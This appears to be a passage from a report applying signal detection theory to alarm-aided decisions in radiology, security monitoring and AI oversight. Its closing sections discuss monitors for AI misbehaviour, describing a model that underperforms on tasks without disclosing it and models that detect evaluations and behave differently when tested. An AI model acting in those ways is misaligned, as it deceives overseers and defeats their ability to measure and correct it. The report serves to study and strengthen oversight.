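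Stating the probabilities can also mislead operators when signals are rare. In the running example, an operator would learn that 15% of alerts are correct and might conclude that they should dismiss most alerts. But if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, they should dismiss an alert only when the case looks at least nine times as much like noise as like a signal. The display therefore needs to show the action threshold as well as the probability.

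### Changing the format of the alert

Changing how the aid words or displays its output seems to do little. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) found that people performed about equally well whether the aid expressed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or a verbal description, with or without a spatial display.

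In theory, graded alarms should work better than yes-or-no alarms, but experiments have produced mixed results. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) reviews several of them. In one driving-simulator study, people drove better when the loudness of a warning reflected the urgency of the danger, partly because the single-level alarm made them react too abruptly. Another study found a benefit only when the aid was prone to false alarms, and in a third, people relied more on the yes-or-no version.

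Swanson suspected that the placement of the levels might explain the disagreement. Her own participants searched for an unusually distorted shape among similar ones. All the aids had a d′ of 2, but the graded ones could call a case uncertain instead of answering. The yes-or-no aid was right 84% of the time. The three graded aids were right in 90%, 94% and 96% of the cases they answered, but the more reliable ones answered fewer cases. An aid of this sensitivity has to leave about half of all cases undecided to reach 96%, and those are the cases where an operator most needs help.

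Every aid improved detection. Graded aids tended to help more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither kind of aid significantly affected how well people learned to do the task themselves. A graded alarm is therefore worth trying where the aid already produces a score, but the organisation should repeat the audit afterwards, with a separate row for each alarm level.

### Feedback, incentives and training

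Feedback on each decision has the best evidence of any remedy that leaves the decision with the operator. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, it brought the gap between students' cutoffs after an alert and after silence close to the ideal when they used the better aid. Feedback is hard to supply after silence because the organisation rarely learns whether there was a signal. Cases with known answers can be used instead, but those used for teaching should be separate from those in the audit. They should also contain missed signals in realistic proportions, because too many would teach operators to distrust silence.

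Feedback should probably cover the operator's own accuracy as well as the aid's. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, and less because they underestimated the AI. Swanson cites earlier evidence that people relied more on an aid after learning how well they and the aid had performed separately. However, Wiczorek and Meyer found no link between students' self-confidence and their use of the aid, so better self-knowledge may not be enough.

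Rewarding people for good decisions has done little by itself. Points for each decision made no clear difference in Bartlett and McCarley's earlier dot experiments. Operators can't easily correct a threshold error by trying harder, because they first have to know which way to move the threshold. Badly designed incentives can also cause the error, for instance if an organisation disciplines people for missing signals but never counts their false alarms.

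Training operators to recognise signals is meant to improve their discrimination, not to correct their threshold. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on training that taught analysts to recognise the flaws that image generators leave behind. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while their cutoff fell by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The cutoff was worth checking because the training showed analysts 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have made them readier to call any image generated. This kind of training makes an operator's own evidence more valuable, but an operator with an aid may still give the aid the wrong weight.

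### Letting operators set the alarm

Many aids let users adjust the alarm threshold. Operators know their work and could make the aid suit it, but Meyer and Sheridan (2017) point out in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that adjustment helps only if users have the relevant information and can set the threshold correctly.

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, tested whether people could set an alert threshold well. Industrial engineering students decided whether to produce or reject items, guided only by a red or green light whose threshold they set. They knew the share of faulty items and the cost of each error, and could change the threshold after every ten items. While choosing a threshold, some also saw the light's hit and correct rejection rates at that setting, and others saw the probability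 that a red or green light would be correct.

In the first experiment, with 72 students, the share of faulty items was either 15% or 85%, and either a miss or a false alarm cost 2.4 times as much as the other error. The table shows how far students moved the alarm threshold, measured in ln β and averaged over the two conditions in each comparison:

| Change in the task | Right move | Students shown hit and correct rejection rates | Students shown the probability that each light is correct |
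|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items fall from 85% to 15% | 3.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| False alarms become the costlier error instead of misses | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Students who saw the probabilities responded almost perfectly to the base rate but hardly at all to the costs. The error persisted even though they could earn up to about $7 for a good score and learned after each item how many points they had gained or lost.

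Afterwards, many students said they had aimed for about 95% on one of the displayed percentages and about 85% on the other. This explains both columns, because the probability that a light is correct depends on the base rate but not on the costs. A student who tries to keep that probability at a fixed percentage must therefore move the threshold when the base rate changes, but ignores the costs.

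Botzer and colleagues recognise that the habit would be damaging if signals were rare. If the operator in the running example wanted at least 80% of alerts to be correct, the aid would catch only about 45% of signals instead of 90%. Working alone, it would cost about 2,750 units per 10,000 cases, compared with 995 at the original setting.

An earlier experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen was more encouraging. According to Botzer and colleagues, participants who adjusted their own thresholds did almost as well as those with an automatic optimal setting, although they moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating the threshold and setting it automatically wherever possible. Operators can still help by reporting changes in the work, such as a new type of fault or a higher cost of delay, so that the organisation can update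 the calculation.

### Rules that operators can rehearse

A rule such as "after silence, report only if you can point to the fault" gives operators a threshold they can apply while looking at a scan, when they can't consult a likelihood ratio of 18.8. A supervisor can also check whether they followed it. The matching rule for alerts might be "after an alert, dismiss the case only if you can say what harmless thing set it off".

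An organisation can test whether such a rule is strict enough by having operators apply it to known cases. If the audited operator can point to a fault in 30% of the signals the aid missed and in 2% of the silent noise cases, the likelihood ratio is 15. This is below the required 18.8, so the rule is too loose. Using it would cost 538 units per 10,000 cases, slightly more than the 500 from passing every silent case. A stricter version might require a fault that matches a listed type. If that reduced the percentages to 21% and 1%, the ratio would be 21 and the cost would be 489 units.

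For the rule after alerts, suppose the operator can find a harmless explanation for 40% of false alerts and 2% of true ones. Finding one favours a false alert by 20 to 1, well above the 9 to 1 needed to dismiss an alert. Together, the two rules would reduce the operator's loss to about 876 units, half its current level and close to the 860 that perfect criteria would achieve.

These figures assume that the operator follows the rules every time. In practice, an operator who already wants to report a case may find something to point to. The rule after silence also excludes signals that have no definite location, such as a slow drift in a machine's readings, so those need a separate rule. A fair trial would audit two groups of operators before and after one group learned the rules and the other had only extra practice.

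### Taking the weighting away from the operator

If operators weigh the aid's answer badly, an organisation can ask them to judge without seeing it and let a fixed rule combine the two answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, evaluate one such rule, the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI each judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

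The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It caught more true positives in every dataset, but rejected more true negatives in only half of them. The researchers built its results by recombining decisions that people had made without advice, so the figures do not show how staff would behave if they worked this way every day.

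The advantage came from disagreements between the first person and the AI:

| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Advised person adopts the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |
| Second person sides with the AI | 71% | 53% |

Berger and colleagues say advice works less well because people cannot tell good advice from bad and because they follow too little of it. These averages suggest that the second reason accounts for most of the difference. With "the AI is right" as the signal, d′ was about 0.4 for advised people and about 0.5 for tie-breakers. The tie-breakers were therefore hardly better at recognising when the AI was right, but they sided with it more often. Adopting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have produced about as many correct decisions, though this need not hold in each dataset.

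When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An organisation that keeps people mainly to catch the AI's errors should therefore hesitate before adopting the tree.

The tree also depends on people who can do the task unaided. With explanations added to the AI's advice, the tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, but it did worse in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right about those reviews only 51% of the time. When the first person disagrees with a correct AI answer, a tie-breaker who guesses will reject that answer half the time. If both people guess and the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 70% of the time.

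The tree works much better with a skilled tie-breaker. For people in the lowest third for accuracy, it was 17 points better than AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the top third, but 1 point worse when the tie-breaker was also from the bottom third. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for this role, since most cases don't need a tie-breaker.

The tree's main drawback is that it needs a second person, which it did in 22% to 49% of cases. In the running example, it would need one in about 13% of cases, because most cases are plainly noise. If all errors were independent, the tree's loss from errors would be 677 units per 10,000 cases, compared with 752 for one operator who used the aid perfectly and 1,007 for one who made half the right shift. Compared with the operator who made half the shift, the tree would be worth its 1,326 extra inspections if each was less than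 a quarter as burdensome as a false alarm. But two people will often miss the same faint signals, which would reduce the benefit.

Another possible rule needs only one person. The operator rates each case before seeing the aid's output, and software then applies one cutoff to the rating if the aid raised an alert and a higher one if it stayed silent. With a fine enough rating scale, this would achieve the 752 units of a perfect operator. The software could also use the aid's exact score, or allow for shared errors by using likelihood ratios measured at each rating. But the operator would have to inspect every case without the aid's marks to guide the search, and would no longer make the final decision. The tree leaves people more control over the decision, because at least one person always supports its final answer.

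Agarwal and Moehring recommend dividing the cases between the AI and people instead. In their analysis, the best policy lets the AI decide when it is confident and gives people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. In the running example, though, the cases where the aid is silent and most confident may include signals of a kind it cannot detect, so an organisation that automated those cases would still have to check a random sample of them.

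## What happens in radiology, security monitoring and the oversight of AI systems

Radiologists, security analysts and the people who oversee AI systems all make decisions with the help of automated alarms. The alarms differ in what silence looks like and in how easily anyone can measure its value:

| Setting | Signal | Alert | Silence | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Cancer | A high score or a prompt to look again | A low score or a "normal" tag | About 6 in 1,000 women |
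| Security monitoring | Attack | An event in the analyst's queue | An event that never reaches the queue | Very low, even among alerts |
| Oversight of AI | Harmful error or misbehaviour | A flagged output or session | No flag | Usually unknown |

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert, received only the X-ray.

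CheXpert gave a probability for each condition instead of a yes-or-no answer. A probability above the condition's base rate works as a graded alert, and one below it as a graded silence. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Their recommendations implied that they typically considered a miss about twice as bad as a false alarm, so they should have recommended either whenever the probability exceeded one third.

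Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a condition as present if five chest specialists, on average, put its probability above 50%. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and the best combination of a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have reached 0.88.

The AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although the radiologists' assessments moved about 18% closer to them. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range.

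To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. The model that fitted best was

log-odds with the AI = 0.88 × log-odds without the AI + 0.26 × ln (likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate)

Someone combining two independent pieces of evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1. For a radiologist who recommends follow-up above a fixed probability, weights of 0.26 and 0.88 move the cutoff only 30% (0.26/0.88) as far as independent evidence would warrant. This falls further short than in the dot experiments, where people made about half of the right shift.

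But undershoot alone cannot explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people whose only error is giving an AI too little weight still decide better with it than without it. The radiologists also erred by treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Seeing an AI's estimate can lead a radiologist to adjust their own in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition and the AI puts one patient's probability at 30%. Taken alone, this is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has already seen a distinct shadow would expect a higher figure from an AI that had examined the same shadow, so 30% may be evidence against the condition for them. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates, but perfect use of the AI would have lowered them.

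The next table divides the cases by what would happen if a radiologist gave the AI's estimate full weight but ignored the overlap. Error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct answer, which is 0 or 1.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Observed change in error with the AI | Change with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
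| Moves the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the observed changes almost exactly cancel, which is why the average accuracy stayed the same.

These radiologists would have needed a different adjustment for each level of their own suspicion, as in the method described earlier for shared errors. Telling them to trust the AI more would have improved some decisions and made others worse. Given how they behaved, the best policy in the study left most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist without AI help. When misses were treated as very serious, the policy involved a radiologist in 51% of cases, usually without showing them the AI's estimate.

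The experiment's main weakness is its standard of truth. The five specialists worked from the same X-rays and histories, so a condition that none of them could see would count as absent. The results were similar under several other standards, including one limited to cases where the specialists' average estimate was clearly above or below 50%.

Other studies test reliance by giving radiologists wrong advice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, which the EDPS attributes to automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine. As with the mammogram experiments described earlier, this fall alone does not show excessive trust, because a study also has to measure how much the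 radiologists' accuracy improved when the AI was right.

### Two kinds of AI output in German breast screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use an AI system.

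The system gave two kinds of output. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it waited until the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious, then displayed an alert marking the suspicious area and asked them to reconsider. The remaining examinations had no tag or alert. At least one radiologist used the system for 260,739 women, with these results:

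| AI output | Examinations | Radiologists' response | Recalls | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" tag | 154,891 | 95% did not go to a conference | 1,905 | 20 | 1% |
| Alert shown after an "unsuspicious" reading | 2,233 | Accepted 1,077 (48%) | 541 | 204 | 38% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The alerts probably account for much of the extra detection, since the 204 cancers found after an alert amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, although Eisemann and colleagues write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed.

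The adjustment matters because the women were not randomly assigned to groups. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and switched to their old software for the rest, so the comparison group contained more cancers to begin with. The researchers weighted the data to correct for this, and several alternative analyses gave similar results.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that sometimes never becomes dangerous. If many of these would have stayed harmless, the detection rate overstates the benefit of finding them. A lower value for a hit would raise the right criterion by the same amount after an alert and after silence.

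### What PRAIM suggests about thresholds

Better outcomes do not show that radiologists used the AI well, because a good aid can help even when people shift their criteria too little. But the published counts allow a rough calculation of the right criteria. Suppose radiologists should be suspicious whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 2%, which makes a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The first three rows of the next table use data from the comparison group, for which the system calculated its tags even though neither radiologist reported in the AI viewer. The last row uses data from the AI group.

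| What the radiologist knows | Cancers found | Probability of cancer | Right β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 1,202 of 201,079 | 0.60% | 3.4 |
| "Normal" tag | 25 of 107,164 | 0.02% | 87 |
| No tag | 1,177 of 93,915 | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| Alert after an "unsuspicious" reading | At least 204 of 2,233 | At least 9% | At most 0.2 |

ln β should be about 4.0 higher for an examination tagged "normal" than for an untagged one, whatever the costs of errors. In the last row, the 9% already includes the radiologist's first impression, so the criterion applies only to what the second look adds. A radiologist should reject the alert only if the evidence from the second look favours a healthy breast by at least 5 to 1.

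Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. The recalls after "normal" tags provide a benchmark for judging these rejections once the follow-up data arrive. Under the contingent criterion rule, the minimum probability of cancer that justifies a recall is the same whatever the AI's output. Only about 1% of women recalled after a "normal" tag had cancer, so if radiologists were following the rule, that minimum was no higher than about 1%. They should then have rejected an alert only when cancer was less than 1% likely, so the 1,156 rejected alerts should include at most about 12 cancers.

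If the follow-up finds many more than 12, radiologists were demanding more evidence after an alert than after a "normal" tag, which is the undershoot seen in the laboratory. A small excess would be weaker evidence of this, because some cancers will have developed since the screening. The consensus conference also complicates the test because it makes the final decision as a group.

The "normal" tag had little visible effect on how often radiologists were suspicious. Of the examinations with this tag, 5.2% went to a conference in the AI group and 5.1% in the comparison group. Radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 7,700 of these examinations in the AI group and 1 in 4,300 in the comparison group. That could mean they looked less carefully after seeing the tag, but the numbers are small and unadjusted, and some radiologists in the comparison group had also seen the tags in their worklist.

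Reading times are similarly ambiguous. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds for those with an alert. Examinations tagged "normal" would probably be quicker to read even without the tag, and the study could not measure reading times without the AI.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged "normal", which amounts to an infinite criterion after silence. Radiologists would read 57% fewer examinations. Compared with screening without AI, the estimated recall rate would be 15% lower and detection almost 17% higher. In the AI group, this policy would have missed 20 cancers and avoided 1,905 recalls. It would have avoided about 94 false alarms for each cancer missed, so at the 49-to-1 cost ratio assumed above, it would be worthwhile even before counting the time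 saved.

### Cancers that both miss

The calculation overstates the value of a "normal" tag because it counts only cancers found at screening. The table omits cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and these may be more common than one would expect because the two can make the same errors.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* indicates roughly how large this problem is for a different AI system. The newest version of that system gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. A lower score was therefore about 8.5 times as common among interval cancers. Some of these cancers were probably not visible at screening, so mistakes shared by the AI and the radiologists do not explain the whole difference. Even so, a lower score is much weaker evidence against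 the cancers that radiologists tend to miss than against those they usually find.

The AI's threshold may also need changing at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where the data differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. A hospital using likelihood ratios from the earlier study would have calculated the wrong criteria.

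### A randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides stronger evidence about outcomes because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read each examination that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read each examination it scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Earlier results, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, showed that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced reading work by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,915 women:

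| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Effective sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| Overall cutoff (c) | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published rates. The screening system as a whole became better at separating cancers from healthy cases. If the AI had only made radiologists readier to recall women, the false-alarm rate would have risen along with the hit rate. The trial was designed to check whether AI made interval cancers much more common, and it found that AI did not. The fall from 1.76 to 1.55 does not establish that AI reduced them, since the 95% range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

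These results do not show whether radiologists shifted their thresholds correctly. The overall cutoff fell by about 0.1, but that figure pools examinations with high and low scores and with one and two readers, and it includes the effect of the marks. To measure the shift, researchers would need the hit and false-alarm rates at each level of the AI's score, preferably for individual radiologists.

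The MASAI trial suggests that an organisation can respond to a high score by collecting more evidence as well as by accepting weaker evidence. A second reader is most useful where the extra evidence could change the decision, and the trial used the score to identify those cases. The same idea matters in security monitoring, where analysts have time to inspect only some of their alerts.

### Which security alerts deserve an analyst's time

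In a security operations centre, detection software monitors a network and puts suspicious events in a queue. An analyst inspects an event and either escalates it for a full investigation or closes it. When the software is silent about an event, usually nobody looks at it.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, decide which events to escalate by the same rule as before, which weighs the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/11 probability of an attack, or about 9%. An analyst who inspects the event should apply this threshold to the probability after inspection. An alert with a 30% probability of an attack before inspection should therefore be escalated unless the analyst's own evidence favours a harmless explanation by more than 4.3 to 1. An alert that starts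 at 2% should be closed unless that evidence favours an attack by at least 4.9 to 1.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their threshold on a public dataset of network traffic, using simulated analysts who followed fixed rules. An analyst who escalated only when the software showed a probability of at least 70% missed many more attacks than one who used the 9% threshold, and had a far higher weighted total of errors, as one would expect when each miss counts as ten false alarms. The simulated analysts had no evidence of their own to add, and the simulation does not show how real analysts would respond to a display with the lower threshold.

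Their design also includes a safety rule that escalates any event with a probability between 45% and 55%, because the software's classification is uncertain in that range. With a threshold of 9%, the rule has no effect, since the analyst would escalate those events anyway. Deciding whether to escalate is hardest near the threshold, even though uncertainty about whether an event is an attack is greatest near 50%.

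This matters when analysts are short of time. The next table shows how much an inspection saves on average, in units of one false alarm, for an analyst with a d′ of 2 who uses the right criterion. The amount saved depends on what happens to alerts that nobody inspects.

| Probability of attack before inspection | Saving if software escalates or closes uninspected alerts, whichever is cheaper | Saving if uninspected alerts are dropped |
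|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 9% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 0.001 | 9.4 |

If the software can escalate alerts on its own, analysts should start with those near the 9% threshold, where inspection is most likely to change the outcome. Inspecting an alert that is 95% likely to be an attack would achieve almost nothing, because the software would escalate it anyway. But if uninspected alerts expire, analysts should start with the most probable attacks.

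### A model in which human review lowers detection

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model a security team with three layers of detection software. An event draws an alert if any layer flags it. Together, the layers catch 98.4% of attacks and flag 14.3% of harmless events, and 2% of all events are attacks. An analyst then reviews some of the alerts, chosen at random, confirming 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The results for two levels of review are:

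| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 89% | 0.7% |

Reviewing every alert greatly reduces false alarms but also causes more attacks to go undetected. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that it is not the best way to detect attacks. Their numbers are illustrative and come from equations, not from a working security team.

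The fall in detection depends on the assumption that the software acts automatically on every alert that nobody reviews. Under that assumption, an analyst can only remove detections. If a team ignored unreviewed alerts instead, detection would rise with more review, from about 11% to 89%. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that failures in the automatic response would favour more human review.

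Compared with no review, full review prevents about 1,330 false alarms per 10,000 events and causes about 20 extra misses. It therefore reduces the total harm from errors unless a miss is nearly 70 times as bad as a false alarm. In Aljumaily and colleagues' model, both error rates change linearly with the share of events reviewed. If each error and each review carries a fixed penalty, the best policy is therefore to review either nothing or as much as possible, rather than an amount in between, as they suggest.

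The model also gives the analyst a fixed criterion, and this is where the contingent criterion rule would help most. An analyst with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.9 and a β of about 1.7. Suppose that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. After an alert, the odds against an attack are about 7 to 1, so the right β is 0.07. The next table shows the effect of changing only this criterion:

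| Policy, per 10,000 events | Attacks missed | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert without review | 3 | 1,398 | 1,726 |
| Review every alert with β = 1.7 | 23 | 70 | 2,365 |
| Review every alert with β = 0.07 | 5 | 402 | 907 |

With the right criterion, the analyst would close an alert only on strong evidence that it was harmless. Detection would stay at about 97%, and full review would cost about half as much as no review. The problem in the original model is that the analyst dismisses alerts too readily given these costs, not that a human reviews them.

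An analyst rarely has evidence about events that triggered no alert, but sometimes an employee reports something odd or an investigation turns up related activity. The analyst should then count the software's silence against an attack only as much as its hit rate justifies. With the running example's 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, silence divides the odds of an attack by 9.5. A stolen password that has already appeared for sale, for example, easily outweighs that reduction.

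### People who look for an AI's mistakes

Laws and company policies often rely on people to catch an AI system's errors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe this task in terms of signal detection. They treat an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal and use "response bias" to mean how readily an overseer reports one.

The distinction helps an organisation choose a remedy. An overseer who cannot recognise errors needs better information or training, while one who notices errors but rarely reports them needs a lower threshold. The EDPS points out that some operators hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. In signal detection terms, the consequences of a false alarm are too severe for them personally, so training them to recognise errors would not solve the problem.

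Overseers looking for unfair outputs first need a definition of unfairness. Suppose a bank's AI rejects a loan application. One overseer might call the decision unfair if a similar applicant from another group received a loan. Another might object only if the AI wrongly rejected one group's applications more often than another's. The two would disagree about which cases contain a signal, so their hit rates would be a poor measure of their relative skill. The second overseer would also need records of many decisions, because a single application cannot show a difference in error rates.

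### When recommendations change the criterion

An AI's recommendation works like an alert or a silence, so it may change an overseer's criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* tested this with 290 people, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and a fifth group could explore the evidence with an AI but received no recommendation.

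Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People without AI were very cautious about saying that a theme was present, with an estimated cutoff of 1.16. The cutoff was 0.19 lower for people who received only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation. It was not significantly different for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation. People with more knowledge of the task were better at it, but their cutoffs were no different.

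The paper calls the lower cutoff a "hidden bias" and recommends designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. But under the contingent criterion rule, people should lower their cutoff when the AI says "present" and raise it when the AI says "absent". The paper reports only one average cutoff for each group, combining both kinds of case, so it cannot show whether people responded too much or too little.

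The average cutoff could also be lower because people occasionally defer to the AI. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1 and a cutoff of 1.16 adopts the AI's answer on a tenth of trials. If the AI is right 70% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, their apparent cutoff falls by about 0.17 and their d′ by less than 0.1. This is close to what the experiment found for people who received only a recommendation. Since the unaided group was so cautious, the change might have been an improvement if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

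### What a silent monitor says about unfamiliar behaviour

Companies also use automated monitors to look for misbehaviour by AI systems. A monitor flags suspicious outputs or sessions, and a person decides whether something is wrong. The harm from missing misbehaviour is hard to estimate because it ranges from a minor shortcut to serious sabotage. The base rate of misbehaviour is also uncertain and may differ greatly from one kind to another.

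A monitor's hit rate may also differ between kinds of misbehaviour, as the earlier aid's did between familiar and new attacks. Suppose that a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5%, that a certain kind of misbehaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions, and that missing it is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Without the monitor, the reviewer's criterion would be 2.0. After silence, it depends on how often the monitor catches that behaviour:

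| Hit rate for this behaviour | Likelihood ratio of silence | Right β after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 19 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 2.0 |

If the monitor catches only 10% of cases, the reviewer should judge a silent session almost as if the monitor did not exist. A reviewer who used the 90% figure for everything would demand about nine times too much evidence.

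Suppose a model does worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and a monitor misses most of these cases. The monitor's hit rate for this behaviour is then below 50%, so its silence can at best halve the odds of the behaviour, whatever its false-alarm rate.

Inspecting one session may not help much either. Suppose the tasks are hard, and the model completes 10% of items when it is underperforming and 16% when it is doing its best. It fails most items either way, so a single failure is only 1.07 times (90/84) as probable when the model is underperforming, which is almost no evidence. To detect this difference reliably, a reviewer would need roughly 500 independent items in each condition.

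This kind of checking belongs to a different part of an organisation from the review of individual alerts. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over many tasks and can lead to changes in the system. A reviewer handling a session with no alert needs to know the monitor's hit rate for each kind of misbehaviour, which has to come from systemic oversight. Without that information, the reviewer has no sound basis for setting a higher criterion after silence.

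### Why repeated silence may add little

Often nobody knows whether a monitor can detect a particular behaviour. The reviewer then has to allow for the possibility that it cannot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitor catches the behaviour 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is blind to it, flagging those sessions no more often than harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of one silence is then

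0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

A second silence adds much less evidence than the first. If the misbehaviour would appear in every session, 20 silent sessions in a row would almost rule out the combination of a working monitor and misbehaviour. But a blind monitor would be silent whether or not there was misbehaviour, so the combined likelihood ratio never falls below 0.5, the probability that the monitor is blind. Raising the ratio for one silence to the 20th power would give less than one in 100,000, which is far too low.

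Tests can reduce this uncertainty by showing what the monitor catches, but only if the test cases resemble real work. Some models can detect when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A monitor's hit rate on misbehaviour in tests may also be a poor guide to its hit rate in ordinary use.

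After silence, a reviewer can raise their criterion by the calculated amount for behaviour that the monitor has reliably caught in realistic tests. For other behaviour, they should keep it close to the criterion they would use without a monitor. That criterion may still be high when the base rate is low, so a silent session is not suspicious in itself. But if an employee reports a problem or the results of the work look wrong, the reviewer should investigate and not dismiss the evidence because the monitor was silent.
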